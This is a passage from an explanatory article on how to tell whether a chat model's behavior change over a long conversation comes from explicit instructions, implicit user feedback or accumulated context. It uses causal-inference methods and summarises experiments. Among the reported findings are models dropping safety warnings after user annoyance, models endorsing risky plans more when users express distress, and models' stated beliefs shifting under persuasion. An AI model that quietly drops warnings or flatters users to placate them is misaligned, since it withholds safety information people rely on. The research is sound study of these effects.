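# Telling explicit instruction apart from implicit feedback as causes of behavior change in long conversations

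## What can change a model's behavior within one conversation

A chat model is a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, that its developer has trained further to answer users' messages. Its behavior often shifts over a long conversation. It may drop caveats, write longer or shorter replies, or agree with a user it disagreed with earlier. Sometimes the user asked for the change, sometimes the user only sounded pleased or annoyed, and sometimes nobody raised the matter and the conversation just got long. These causes tend to occur in the same conversation, so they are hard to tell apart afterward. Researchers try to separate them with controlled experiments, reruns of recorded conversations with one part edited, measurements inside the network, and searches of transcripts.

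### What the model reads before each reply

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed after training, so any difference in behavior between turn 1 and turn 40 must come from the input or from chance. Chance plays a part because the model picks its words partly at random, which is why researchers compare rates over many samples. The input, called the context, includes the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the application), the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, and the output of any tools.

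Only the text of the conversation carries over between turns. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless"; a chat works because the application adds each reply to the next request. In Anthropic's equivalent guide for the Claude models, *Using the Messages API*, the application also sends the full history every time. Both companies now offer to store the history on their servers so that the application sends only the newest message, but the model still needs the earlier text, and OpenAI still bills for all of it.

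Anthropic's *Context windows* divides each turn into an input phase, in which the model reads the history and the new message, and an output phase, in which it writes text that becomes part of the next turn's input. If a reply at turn 8 happens to leave out a caveat, the model reads that caveat-free reply at turn 9. This also helps experimenters, because they can write the earlier "assistant" turns in a request by hand instead of using the model's own replies.

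The model may not see the whole history. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the product shortens it, favoring the newest and most relevant material. The user may not know which parts remain, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a different approach, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the older turns. This could make it much harder to tell what caused a change in behavior, because an annoyed remark might survive only as a summary line such as "user prefers no caveats", which reads as an instruction. Some Claude models also keep their earlier private reasoning in the context, while older ones drop it, and on several Claude models a developer can insert a new system instruction partway through a chat. The transcript on the user's screen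 may therefore lack the text that changed the model's behavior.

### In-context learning

This kind of adaptation is usually called in-context learning. *Nested Learning* (2025) traces the term to Brown and colleagues' 2020 paper on few-shot learning and defines its original meaning as a model's ability to infer and perform a new task solely from its context. In the standard demonstration, the context lists a few English words with their French translations, then one more English word, which the model translates.

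Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that such lists are a narrow special case. They say some kind of in-context learning occurs whenever earlier text helps predict later text beyond what the current input and its position in the sequence reveal. This includes instructions, role-play prompts and even matching a pronoun to its noun. In the broad sense, which is the useful one here, in-context learning is a change in behavior that examples or other text in the context produce without changing the weights.

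How a fixed network manages this is only partly understood. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, analyzed the transformer block, the unit that language models stack many times over. In it an attention layer, which draws in information from elsewhere in the context, feeds a second layer known as an MLP. They showed that running the block with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without that context on slightly different MLP weights. Write T for the block, W for those weights, C for the context and x for the current input:

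T_W(C, x) = T_{W+ΔW}(x)

The shift ΔW depends on the context and is low-rank, so it alters the weight matrix along only a few directions. The stored weights don't change, and the shift disappears when the context is removed.

Under the broad definition, in-context learning includes obeying an instruction, reacting to the user's annoyance and imitating earlier replies. Saying that "the model learned it in context" therefore rules out retraining but does not identify what caused the change.

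### Three candidate causes

In an invented conversation, a user asks a coding assistant for a series of scripts and database commands. At first the assistant attaches a warning to each answer, such as to back up the table or test the code somewhere safe. At turn 3 the user says "just give me the code". At turn 7 the user says "ugh, another lecture", apparently because the assistant has added another warning. By turn 20 the context holds a dozen replies without warnings, and the new reply has none either. The assistant may have dropped the warnings because of the instruction, the complaint, its own earlier replies, or some combination of these.

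The change may have come from a directive, which states what the model should do, such as "just give me the code". It may have come from implicit feedback, which shows approval or displeasure through words or tone without saying what to do, as in the remark about the lecture. Or it may have come from the accumulated context, meaning the earlier turns apart from any directive or feedback in them. A dozen replies containing only code serve as examples of what a reply in this conversation looks like, and the model may just be continuing the pattern.

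There is evidence for the last of these in a setting with no user to give orders or complain. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran models as agents in eight environments, including mazes, web tasks and crafting games, where the model acts, reads the result and acts again. Agents that saw only the latest six rounds did better than agents that saw their full history. With the shorter history, the average score rose from 54.4 to 64.9 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and from 48.3 to 58.6 for Llama3.1-8B, but by only 1.4 points for GPT-4o-mini. In the small models, each word of a new reply attended disproportionately to words at about the same position in earlier replies. As the history grew longer, attention to the model's own past output increased, while attention to the user's input stayed roughly level.

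Wan and colleagues call this conversational inertia and suggest that the model treats its own replies as examples to copy. Attention patterns are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. The result is a good reason to treat accumulated context as a separate cause of behavior change. But the models tested were small or old and the tasks were repetitive, so we can infer little about how strong that cause is when a current model chats with a person.

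### Borderline cases

Papers use "implicit feedback" in different senses. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that in research on human-computer interaction, explicit feedback means ratings and corrections, and implicit feedback means clicks, skips and time spent on a page. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses "implicit feedback" for remarks in the chat itself, including ones that spell out the fix. Under the annotation scheme in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, any message with direct evaluative language is explicit, which would probably include "ugh, another lecture". Here, feedback is implicit when the user reacts without giving an instruction, so the model has to work out what to do.

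*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the closest distinction to the one between explicit instruction and implicit feedback. It extracts two kinds of signal from a user's reply: an evaluative signal about how good the last action was, and a directive signal about how it should have been different. Many messages contain both.

| Message or behavior | Example from | How it counts here |
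|---|---|---|
| "thanks, looks good" | Wang and colleagues | Implicit feedback only |
| "you should have checked the file first" | Wang and colleagues | A correction: displeasure plus an implied directive |
| "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" | Liu and colleagues | A directive, with a hint that the first plot fell short |
| "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step" | Liu and colleagues | Approval, then a directive |
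| The user repeats an earlier requirement | *The Verification Horizon* | A directive in form; the repetition implies displeasure |
| The user's messages get shorter and shorter | *The Verification Horizon* | Implicit feedback at most, visible only across several turns |

Some messages may not be feedback. One rule a system learned in *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) is that a weak "OK" may mean the user received the answer rather than accepted it.

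If every informative complaint counted as an instruction, implicit feedback would disappear as a category, because almost any displeasure has a remedy that can be guessed. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) comes close to counting complaints this way. Its "directive" signals include complaints about a requirement the agent ignored, and preferences that a shopper reveals by comparing products. That definition makes sense for collecting training data, where the aim is to find anything an agent could improve on, but it is too broad for working out what caused a change in behavior.

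The running example doesn't cleanly separate instruction from feedback. "Lecture" identifies what annoyed the user, so a model can easily infer the rule "no lectures"; a bare "ugh" would be a purer case of implicit feedback. "Just give me the code" also expresses some impatience, and it's unclear whether the user meant that one answer or all later ones.

### What a correction carries

Corrections are the hardest messages to classify because a single one can influence the model in three ways. Suppose the user of the coding assistant writes, "No, this crashes on an empty list. Did you even test it?" The user is reporting where the code fails, expressing displeasure, and implicitly asking the model to fix the crash and perhaps to test more carefully from now on. If the next reply includes a test suite and an apology, any of the three could be the cause.

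A user's complaint about code can contain information, an implied directive and displeasure, and changing the message can separate them. "This crashes on an empty list, my fault for not mentioning those" keeps the information and the directive but removes the displeasure. An error message from a tool can report the same crash with no person involved. A user can also mistakenly "correct" code that works, so that the displeasure and the directive are real but the information is false. These distinctions matter for judging a model because changing an answer after learning a fact is quite different from changing it to placate someone.

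Existing taxonomies separate only some of these parts. Liu and colleagues, following an earlier scheme, distinguish users who only say that a reply was wrong from users who also say how to fix it, and they add categories for rephrased requests and clarification requests. These categories isolate the directive fairly well, but they don't distinguish a calm "that's wrong" from a furious one, or a true one from a false one. Even without those distinctions, two annotators applying the full set of categories reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

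### Feedback in the conversation and feedback in training

A user's reactions can also affect a later version of the model, when developers use ratings and chat logs to work out which replies people liked and adjust the weights. This section considers feedback only when it acts within the conversation, as text the model reads.

The same user message can affect a model's behavior through the context and, during training, through the weights. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) separated these routes in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*. They trained customer-service agents against a simulated user. With each message, the simulator also labeled the user's move, such as confirming or challenging, but the agents never saw these labels. One group of agents learned only from whether the task succeeded in the end. For the other group, the label also became a score of +1, 0 or −1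 for the agent's preceding actions. Agents in both groups could read the user's messages, but those trained with the extra scores did better by an average of 5.91 percentage points at one model size and 10.22 at a larger one, a gain that came through the weights.

The two routes can interact. Past training on users' reactions may be why a model responds to annoyance in the context at all. Some systems also update their weights during use. Wang and colleagues built one that updates the model from live conversations while people keep using it, and in simulations it adapted to a user's preferences within about ten sessions. Anyone studying such a system has to check that the weights stayed the same throughout the conversation before attributing a change in behavior to the context.

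### Why the cause matters

The *Model Spec* gives different authority to the three possible causes of a behavior change. The model should follow a user's explicit instruction unless something higher-ranking forbids it. A user's displeasure can override only "guidelines", the weakest class of defaults, which contextual cues can override without an explicit instruction. The model's own earlier messages have no authority. OpenAI illustrates the need for defaults with a request for code, where the model could either explain at length or just deliver code that runs. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the summary in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentioned no change to these levels of authority.

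If the directive at turn 3 removed the warnings, the assistant did what it was told, and the only question is whether it applied the instruction too broadly. If the annoyance at turn 7 caused the change, whether it was appropriate depends on what the warnings were for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lets tone and style adapt to implicit cues but lets truthfulness and objectivity change only on explicit instruction, because they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Padding about best practice is presumably style, but a warning that a command will delete the user's data is harder to classify that way. If the dozen bare replies caused the change, nobody chose it.

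The remedies also differ. Wan and colleagues raised their agents' scores by periodically clearing old turns, and something similar might restore warnings that had faded through imitation. But clearing the early turns of this conversation would also delete the user's instruction to "just give me the code". If that instruction was why the warnings stopped, they would return against the user's stated wish.

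## What it means to say that one part of a conversation caused the change

Saying that the instruction at turn 3 made the coding assistant drop its warnings means that the assistant would have kept them in the same conversation without that instruction. Hernán and Robins (2020) define causes this way in *Causal Inference*, a textbook for health and social scientists. Their first example is Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. The transplant caused his death if he would have been alive without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one patient, so medical researchers generally compare averages across groups.

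Models are easier to study in this respect because an experimenter can send the same conversation to a model hundreds of times, then change one message and send the new version hundreds of times.

### A difference between two rates

Write c for the actual context, c′ for a context in which one part is different, and B for the behavior rate, meaning the share of repeated samples from the same context in which the behavior appears. The effect of that part is

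effect = B(c) − B(c′)

If the assistant omits the warning in 90% of samples from the actual context and in 50% of samples from the same context without the directive, the directive's effect is 40 percentage points. Removing or neutralizing part of a context to measure its effect is called an ablation. Two contexts that differ in only one feature, such as tone, are called a minimal pair.

The size of the effect depends on what goes into c′. An experimenter could delete "ugh, another lecture", or replace it with "ok, next one" or "thanks, good point about the backups". The thank-you message would probably produce the largest difference, because it swaps displeasure for approval. Deleting the message removes a whole turn along with the complaint. "The annoyance caused it" is therefore incomplete until someone says what the annoyance is compared with. For most purposes "ok, next one" seems the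 fairest choice, since it keeps the turn and removes only the displeasure.

### Why one sample per condition is not enough

Suppose that neutralizing the complaint lowers the share of replies that omit the warning from 90% to 80%. A researcher who draws one reply from the original context and one from the neutralized context will see no difference 74% of the time, because both replies will include the warning or both will omit it. In 18% of cases, only the reply from the neutralized context will include the warning, which correctly suggests that the complaint made omission more likely. In the other 8%, only the reply from the original context will include it, which suggests the opposite.

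With n samples from each context and true rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

With 100 samples from each context and rates of 90% and 80%, the standard error of the difference is 5 points, so a 95% confidence interval around the 10-point effect runs from about 0 to 20 points. Narrowing the interval to 5 to 15 points takes about 400 samples from each context.

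Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick its most likely next word every time, does not make replays fully repeatable. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2027) took recorded conversations, replaced one of the model's replies with a neutral placeholder, and let the model continue from there. They then took 60 of these edits, each the one with the largest first-run effect in its conversation, and ran them twice more at temperature zero. Only 43 of the 60 had the same kind of effect (better, worse or no change) in all three runs. Some of the first-run effects were probably large by luck, so a random selection of edits might give a different result. Still, a conversation can come out differently the second time even if nobody edits it, so a replay needs an unedited rerun for comparison.

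More samples improve the estimate of the rate, but they can't show what caused a particular reply. With rates of 90% and 50%, between 40 and 50 of every 100 replies from the actual context lack a warning that they would have had without the directive, but we can't tell from the rates which replies these are.

### Three causes in one design

With three suspected causes, an experimenter can build a context for every combination of them, eight in all. This is a 2×2×2 factorial design. In the running example, the factors are the directive "just give me the code" (D), the feedback "ugh, another lecture" (F), and the accumulated turns, here the dozen or so bare replies from turn 7 onward (A). Where D or F is absent, a neutral message takes its place. Where A is absent, short placeholders stand in for the bare replies. The experimenter then samples the reply at turn 20 many times from each context.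 These invented rates show how often it has no warning:

| User's messages | Placeholders | Bare replies (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 20% |
| Feedback (F) | 15% | 50% |
| Directive (D) | 60% | 80% |
| Both (D + F) | 70% | 90% |

Together the three parts raise the rate from 5% to 90%, a change of 85 points. Two obvious ways of measuring each part's contribution give different answers. Removing one part at a time from the full context lowers the rate by 40 points for D, 10 for F and 20 for A, which sum to 70. Adding one part at a time to the neutral context raises it by 55, 10 and 15, which sum to 80. Neither sum is 85, because the effect of each part depends on which others are present. For instance, removing the directive lowers the rate by only 40 points because the complaint and the bare replies together still produce a rate of 50%.

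When the bare replies are present and the directive is absent, the feedback raises the rate from 20% to 50%. Neither method makes that comparison. The feedback's effect is 10 points by either method, which makes its influence look small and steady. It would be true to say that the complaint hardly mattered in this conversation, but badly wrong to say the same for a user who complained without ever giving an instruction.

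Statisticians call this an interaction and measure it as a difference between differences. Without the directive, the interaction between F and A is (50 − 20) − (15 − 5) = 20 points. With the directive, it is (90 − 80) − (70 − 60) = 0. Each figure combines four rates, so it is noisier than a comparison of two. At 100 samples per context, the 95% interval around the 20-point interaction would run from about 5 to 35.

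The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. The feedback multiplies the odds of a missing warning by about 3.4 without the bare replies and by 4 with them, so there is hardly any interaction when measured in odds. Percentage points are the better scale for judging how many users don't get a warning, but the odds also help in judging whether the model combines the two influences in an unusual way.

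### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, from game theory, makes the contributions sum to the total. Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide winnings among cooperating players. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a player's share as "his expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Applying this to a conversation means adding the parts to the neutral context one at a time, recording how much the rate rises at each step, and averaging each part's rises over every possible order.

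Three parts can arrive in six orders. The feedback adds 30 points when it comes after the bare replies but before the directive, and 10 points in each of the other five orders. Its average contribution is 80/6, or about 13.3 points.

| Method | D | F | A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one part from the full context | 40 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Add one part to the neutral context | 55 | 10 | 15 | 80 |
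| Shapley average | 50.8 | 13.3 | 20.8 | 85 |

(The Shapley row sums to exactly 85 before rounding.)

*SAVOIR* (2026) applies the same calculation to dialogue, dividing the value of a conversation among its individual utterances. The shares always sum to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty set, which is 90 − 5 in the example. This is convenient, but a share need not be an effect that anyone could observe. The feedback's share of 13.3 points is an average. The feedback adds either 10 or 30 points, depending on the context, and the average doesn't show which applies.

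The averaging also gives equal weight to orders that could not occur in the conversation, such as the bare replies coming before the remarks that helped produce them. If the directive caused most of those replies, some of the 20.8 points credited to A arguably belong to D. A study with three factors can publish all eight rates, which contain all the information in the Shapley shares and more. The shares are more useful when there are many parts, because the number of combinations doubles with each added part and passes a million at 20 parts. But researchers then have to estimate the shares from a sample of the combinations.

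### What experiments have crossed so far

No published study appears to cross directive, feedback and accumulated context in one design. In the nearest, *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave Gemma, an open model from Google, number puzzles with no solution and had the user reject every answer. A second model rated each reply for expressed frustration from 0 to 10. With both the rejections and Gemma's earlier replies in the context, about 80% of replies eventually scored 5 or more. When the experimenters replaced the earlier replies with a note saying they had been omitted, the share was about 14% by turn 5. When they kept the replies but changed the rejections to messages such as "Continue" or "Okay", the share was negligible and the mean score stayed flat at about 1.7.

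This looks like a large interaction, since neither the rejections nor the visible replies had much effect without the other. The design lacks a fourth condition, with neutral messages and hidden replies, but frustration was already so low with neutral messages alone that hiding the replies could hardly have reduced it further. A bigger reservation is that the rejections expressed disapproval and also told the model its answer was wrong. The comparison between 80% and 14% is also rough, because the 80% figure comes from conversations of up to eight turns and the 14% figure from turn 5.

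Soligo and colleagues also tried something close to a directive, adding reassurance such as "Stay positive" to the user's messages. This lowered the mean frustration score from 4.3 to 2 in three-turn conversations. But they were producing calm replies for training data and didn't combine the reassurance with hidden replies or neutral feedback, so it is unknown how a directive would change the interaction.

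The effects of emotion and conversation length are easy to confuse, because people who express their feelings tend to write several messages. Shin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, tried to separate them. Their simulated users planned risky moves, like quitting a job to write full-time on a side income of about $75 a month. One version gave all the facts in a single message, another spread the same facts over several turns, and a third added distress to the multi-turn version. A separate model scored how strongly each reply encouraged the plan, from 0 to 100. The average scores across six commercial models were 12.2, 18.6 and 31.5, respectively.

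Distress therefore added 12.9 points when length was held constant. The effect was statistically significant in five of the six models, but not in Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers ran each combination of model, scenario and version six times at temperature 1, so the overall average is more reliable than the figure for any one model. Spreading out the facts added 6.4 points. This increase was not significant (p = 0.083), but the lack of significance is weak evidence that length has no effect.

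This experiment also lacks a fourth condition, in which the user expresses distress in a single message, so it can't show whether distress needs a long conversation to have its effect. Every version also included the demand "Just tell me it'll be fine", which is close to a directive. The 12.9-point effect of distress was therefore measured only with that demand present, and it could be larger or smaller without it.

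Two other factorial studies vary other factors, but not whether the user gives an instruction. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) is a true 2×2×2 experiment that crosses single-turn or multi-turn format, conventional or alternative treatment, and positive or negative framing of the question. *Stated Preference for Interaction and Continued Engagement (SPICE)* (2025) crosses the user's tone, the format of the dialogue, and whether the model reads a preamble about a scientific study.

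### Effects that pass through later replies

In the Gemma experiment, the rejections helped produce frustrated replies, which then seem to have produced more frustration. The same could happen with the coding assistant, because the complaint at turn 7 changes the reply at turn 7, and that reply stays in the context for every later turn. Statisticians call this mediation, which means that a cause acts partly by changing something in between, the mediator, which then affects the outcome.

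An experimenter can replace the complaint with "ok, next one" and estimate either the direct or the total effect. To estimate the direct effect, the experimenter keeps all the later replies as recorded and samples only turn 20. That context contains D and A, so by the invented figures the rate falls from 90% to 80%, an effect of 10 points. To estimate the total effect, the experimenter has the model regenerate every reply from turn 7 onward. If some warnings return along the way and the final rate falls to 65%, the total effect is 25 points, of which 15 came through the intervening replies.

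The direct effect shows whether the complaint still influences the model at turn 20 because it is still in the context. The total effect shows whether the conversation would have gone differently if the user had not complained. A researcher who kept the replies fixed and concluded that the complaint mattered by only 10 points would be ignoring most of its effect.

Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), a paper that first appeared in 2001, gives the formal definitions. Let x be the complaint, x* the neutral message, Z the replies in between and Y the outcome, with subscripts showing what the experimenter sets. The controlled direct effect fixes the replies at some chosen text z:

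CDE = E(Y_{x,z}) − E(Y_{x*,z})

The answer can change with z. In the example it is 10 points if z is the recorded bare replies, but the complaint might matter more, or less, if z were a series of replies full of warnings. The natural direct effect uses whatever replies the model would have written after the neutral message:

NDE = E(Y_{x,Z_{x*}}) − E(Y_{x*})

Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is the effect of treatment when aspirin use stays as it would be without treatment. It is zero because this patient would then take no aspirin, and the treatment would do nothing. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the patient takes aspirin both with and without treatment.

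Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because they require testing the same patient with and without treatment. With a model, an experimenter can generate replies after the neutral message, paste them in after the complaint, and sample the final reply. But the result may be a strange conversation in which the user complains about lectures and the assistant keeps lecturing, and the model might respond to that strangeness.

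To measure an indirect effect, the experimenter also has to splice, combining the neutral message with the replies that followed the complaint. This is the 80% context above, and the difference between it and the 65% context is the indirect effect of 15 points. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that the controlled approach avoids some demanding assumptions but can't measure an indirect effect, because no choice of fixed replies blocks the direct route.

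Li and colleagues used both kinds of procedure. When they neutralized all of a model's earlier replies, they regenerated only its final reply. When they neutralized a single reply, an intervention they call Turn Surgery, they regenerated everything after it. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared directly because the procedures measure different things.

Mediation can also mislead methods that score how much each earlier turn influenced a reply. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that promises a full insurance refund at turn 28. Scoring all the earlier turns in one pass gives the most credit to turn 27, a cancellation notice that doesn't mention insurance, and misses turn 23, where the user gave a health reason for canceling. Across four open models, single-pass methods found 11–38% of the original sources. Working backward and repeating the scoring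 for each intermediate turn found 82–94%. The researchers traced facts, and changes in style may be harder to trace. But a single pass over the coding conversation could easily credit the bare reply at turn 19 and miss the instruction at turn 3 that led to it.

### User messages that depend on earlier replies

Even an experimenter who regenerates every assistant reply usually leaves the user's later messages as recorded, although those messages were also consequences of earlier replies. For example, a user might write "ugh, another lecture" because the assistant had just given one.

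Hernán and Robins discuss the equivalent problem in medicine for time-varying treatments, such as a drug that a patient takes in some months and not in others. They argue that such a treatment has no single effect until someone specifies which two strategies to compare. Similarly, "the effect of the user's annoyance" could mean the effect of one complaint at turn 7 compared with none, or of a habit of complaining compared with patience. If each of 20 user messages is either annoyed or neutral, there are over a million possible schedules of annoyance. Strategies can also be dynamic, meaning that the treatment depends on what has happened so far, as when a user complains whenever a warning appears. Real users presumably behave more like this than like a fixed schedule.

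Freezing the user's messages means replaying them on a fixed schedule, however the model responds. Li and colleagues state that their effects hold given the recorded user messages and exclude any later adaptation by the user. The advantage is that only the edit and the model's response to it change, but the user's messages may stop making sense. For example, if removing the directive brings the warnings back at turn 5, a recorded "perfect, keep them like that" at turn 6 would seem to praise the warnings.

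Freezing can also exaggerate an effect. Without the directive, a persistent user might have complained at turns 5, 6 and 8 and ended up with bare code anyway. A frozen replay leaves out those extra complaints, so the directive could appear to make a large difference when it would have made almost none with that user.

Alternatively, another model can play the user and respond to the new replies. *BayesBench* (2026), which tracks how a model's beliefs change as evidence arrives, includes both approaches. In the passive version, each piece of evidence follows a fixed assistant reply of "Noted." In the active version, a simulated user steers toward the next fact while the model under test replies freely. After each turn, the experimenters ask for the model's current judgment without keeping the question or answer in the conversation.

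A simulated user supplies the reactions that a frozen user lacks, but the estimated effect then depends on the simulator. A simulated user that never loses patience would understate how a person who complains readily would react. The simulator also adds randomness, because two runs can differ in the user's wording as well as the model's, so the experimenter needs more samples. It seems sensible to run both versions. If a frozen user and a simulated one give similar estimates, the user's adaptation probably isn't causing the result.

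Logs of real conversations contain real reactions, but analyzing them raises a statistical problem that Hernán and Robins call treatment-confounder feedback. An early complaint affects whether the next reply contains a warning, and that warning affects whether the user complains again. An analyst estimating the effect of both complaints has reason to compare conversations with similar intervening replies, because those replies influenced the second complaint. But the first complaint also influenced those replies, so the comparison can itself introduce bias.

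Their worked example is a hypothetical trial with 32,000 HIV patients and two rounds of treatment. The first round affects the patients' immune cell counts. The trial then assigns the second round at random, with a probability of 0.8 for patients whose count is low and 0.4 for the rest. Although treatment has no effect on final health, comparing patients with the same cell count makes it look harmful, because those who received both rounds score 8 points lower than those who received neither, whether the count was high or low.

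The remedy is to average over the counts in the proportions that each treatment would produce. This is the g-formula, which *Sensitivity Analysis for Marginal Structural Models* (2022) credits to Robins's work in 1986. For two rounds of treatment, a₀ and a₁, with an intermediate measurement l, it is

E[Y(a₀, a₁)] = Σ_l E[Y | a₀, l, a₁] × P(l | a₀)

For the trial, it gives an average score of 60 whether patients always get treatment or never do, so the false effect disappears.

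This is hard to apply to conversation logs. The intermediate "measurement" is a whole reply, and two long conversations almost never contain the same replies, so an analyst has to reduce each reply to a few labels and hope that they capture what mattered. Some researchers ask a narrower question instead. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) used 280 rated turns from seven people to estimate how different tool-use policies would have performed. They evaluated each turn given the conversation up to that point and don't claim an unbiased estimate of how a policy would perform over a whole conversation.

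## Experiments that separate new instructions from added context

Every new instruction also adds text, so a model that behaves differently after ten instructions may be responding to what they ask for or to the ten extra turns of conversation. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing the user's request while keeping the number of turns the same, and by adding text that gives no instruction about the behavior they measure. The results seem to conflict. Extra turns did no harm in one careful control, but reading a long book changed many of a model's political answers.

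### Changing the request while matching the number of turns

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turned ordinary test questions into conversations in which the user's request changes. They describe a request as a function (the task) plus arguments (its details). In a request to find a restaurant in New York, finding a restaurant is the function and New York is an argument. The user can reveal a new detail (being vegan), revise an old one (Brooklyn instead of New York), or switch to a related task (booking a table).

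Each conversation was built backward from a benchmark question with a known answer. The last turn always arrives at the original question, so the benchmark's answer key can score the final reply. For the earlier turns, a language model generates wrong details for the user to correct later and preliminary tasks that lead naturally to the real one. Automated checks discard generated tasks whose details would change the final answer. In most experiments, templates supply the user's messages, and the corrections fix the user's own mistakes ("Wait, I need to correct that"). The simulated user never praises or scolds the model, so the design tests directives with hardly any implicit feedback.

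In the main test, each kind of change happened twice, for six changes over seven turns. The table shows accuracy (%) on the original question and at the end of the conversation.

| Model | GSM8K (school math) | BIRD-SQL (database queries) | BrowseComp+ (search) | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
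| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

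Most models could make only 100 tool calls per turn on the software tasks, and some, including GPT-5.1, used them all searching through files, so a score of zero doesn't show that a model had lost the ability to program. The math results are the most consistent, with every model losing 16 to 22 points.

A seven-turn conversation contains more text than a single question as well as more changes of request, so these losses could come from either. To find out, Tack and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on the math problems in conversations of different lengths:

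| Conversation | Turns | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 1 | 98.0% |
| One reveal, one revision, one switch | 4 | 87.0% |
| The same changes, plus three repeated messages | 7 | 87.5% |
| Two reveals, two revisions, two switches | 7 | 82.0% |

Repeating messages without changing the request didn't lower accuracy, whereas adding more changes did. Tack and colleagues conclude that the changes, rather than the number of turns, cause most of the loss. The control is sensible, but the estimates are noisy. With 200 problems per condition, the 95% interval for the effect of the repeats runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 7, and the interval for the 5.5-point gap between the two seven-turn conditions includes zero. If both conditions used the same problems, which seems likely, a problem-by-problem comparison would narrow these intervals. Repeating a message also restates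 what the user wants, which could hide some harm from the extra length.

The same paper has a stronger comparison, between conversations with only two reveals, only two revisions or only two switches, which all have three turns. On the math problems, GPT-5.1 scored 97.0% with reveals, 96.5% with revisions and 87.0% with switches. GPT-5.5 scored 96.0%, 97.0% and 87.5%. GPT-5.1's score was about 10 points lower with switches than with reveals, with an interval of roughly 5 to 15. The pattern was similar for database queries but not for search, where reveals lowered GPT-5.5's score the most, from 65% to 46%.

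A switch gives the model a new instruction but also leaves a finished answer to a different question in the context. Some evidence suggests that models lose track of which request is current. When asked to state what the user wanted, GPT-5.1 was right 98% of the time after two reveals but 82% after two switches. Restating the full current request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries with switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for the single question. Testing whether the old answers cause the confusion would require removing them while keeping the switch.

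*When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) includes a similar control, with a less reassuring result. It compares conversations in which the user's request changes with conversations of the same number of turns in which it doesn't. On most types of task, the open model Qwen3.5-122B stayed fairly close to its single-question score when the request was stable. But on math problems from GSM8K, its score fell from 0.952 to 0.667 even when the request stayed the same, and changing the request didn't lower it further. The drop amounts to about six problems out of 21, so its size is very uncertain. The paper attributes the drop to premature commitment, meaning the model settled on an answer too soon.

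### Adding text without an instruction

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question, gave it an activity that filled its context, and then asked the question again. In some runs, which used moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety concerns, another model debated it or tried to persuade it for up to ten rounds. In others, the model read a political work of up to 80,000 words or researched it online, and the questions covered 51 political issues such as gun control.

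They measured stated beliefs by having the model choose between two positions. To measure behavior, they had it make a decision, such as whether to admit a traveler without documents, and a second model judged which position the decision reflected. The table shows the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage of behaviors that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
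|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
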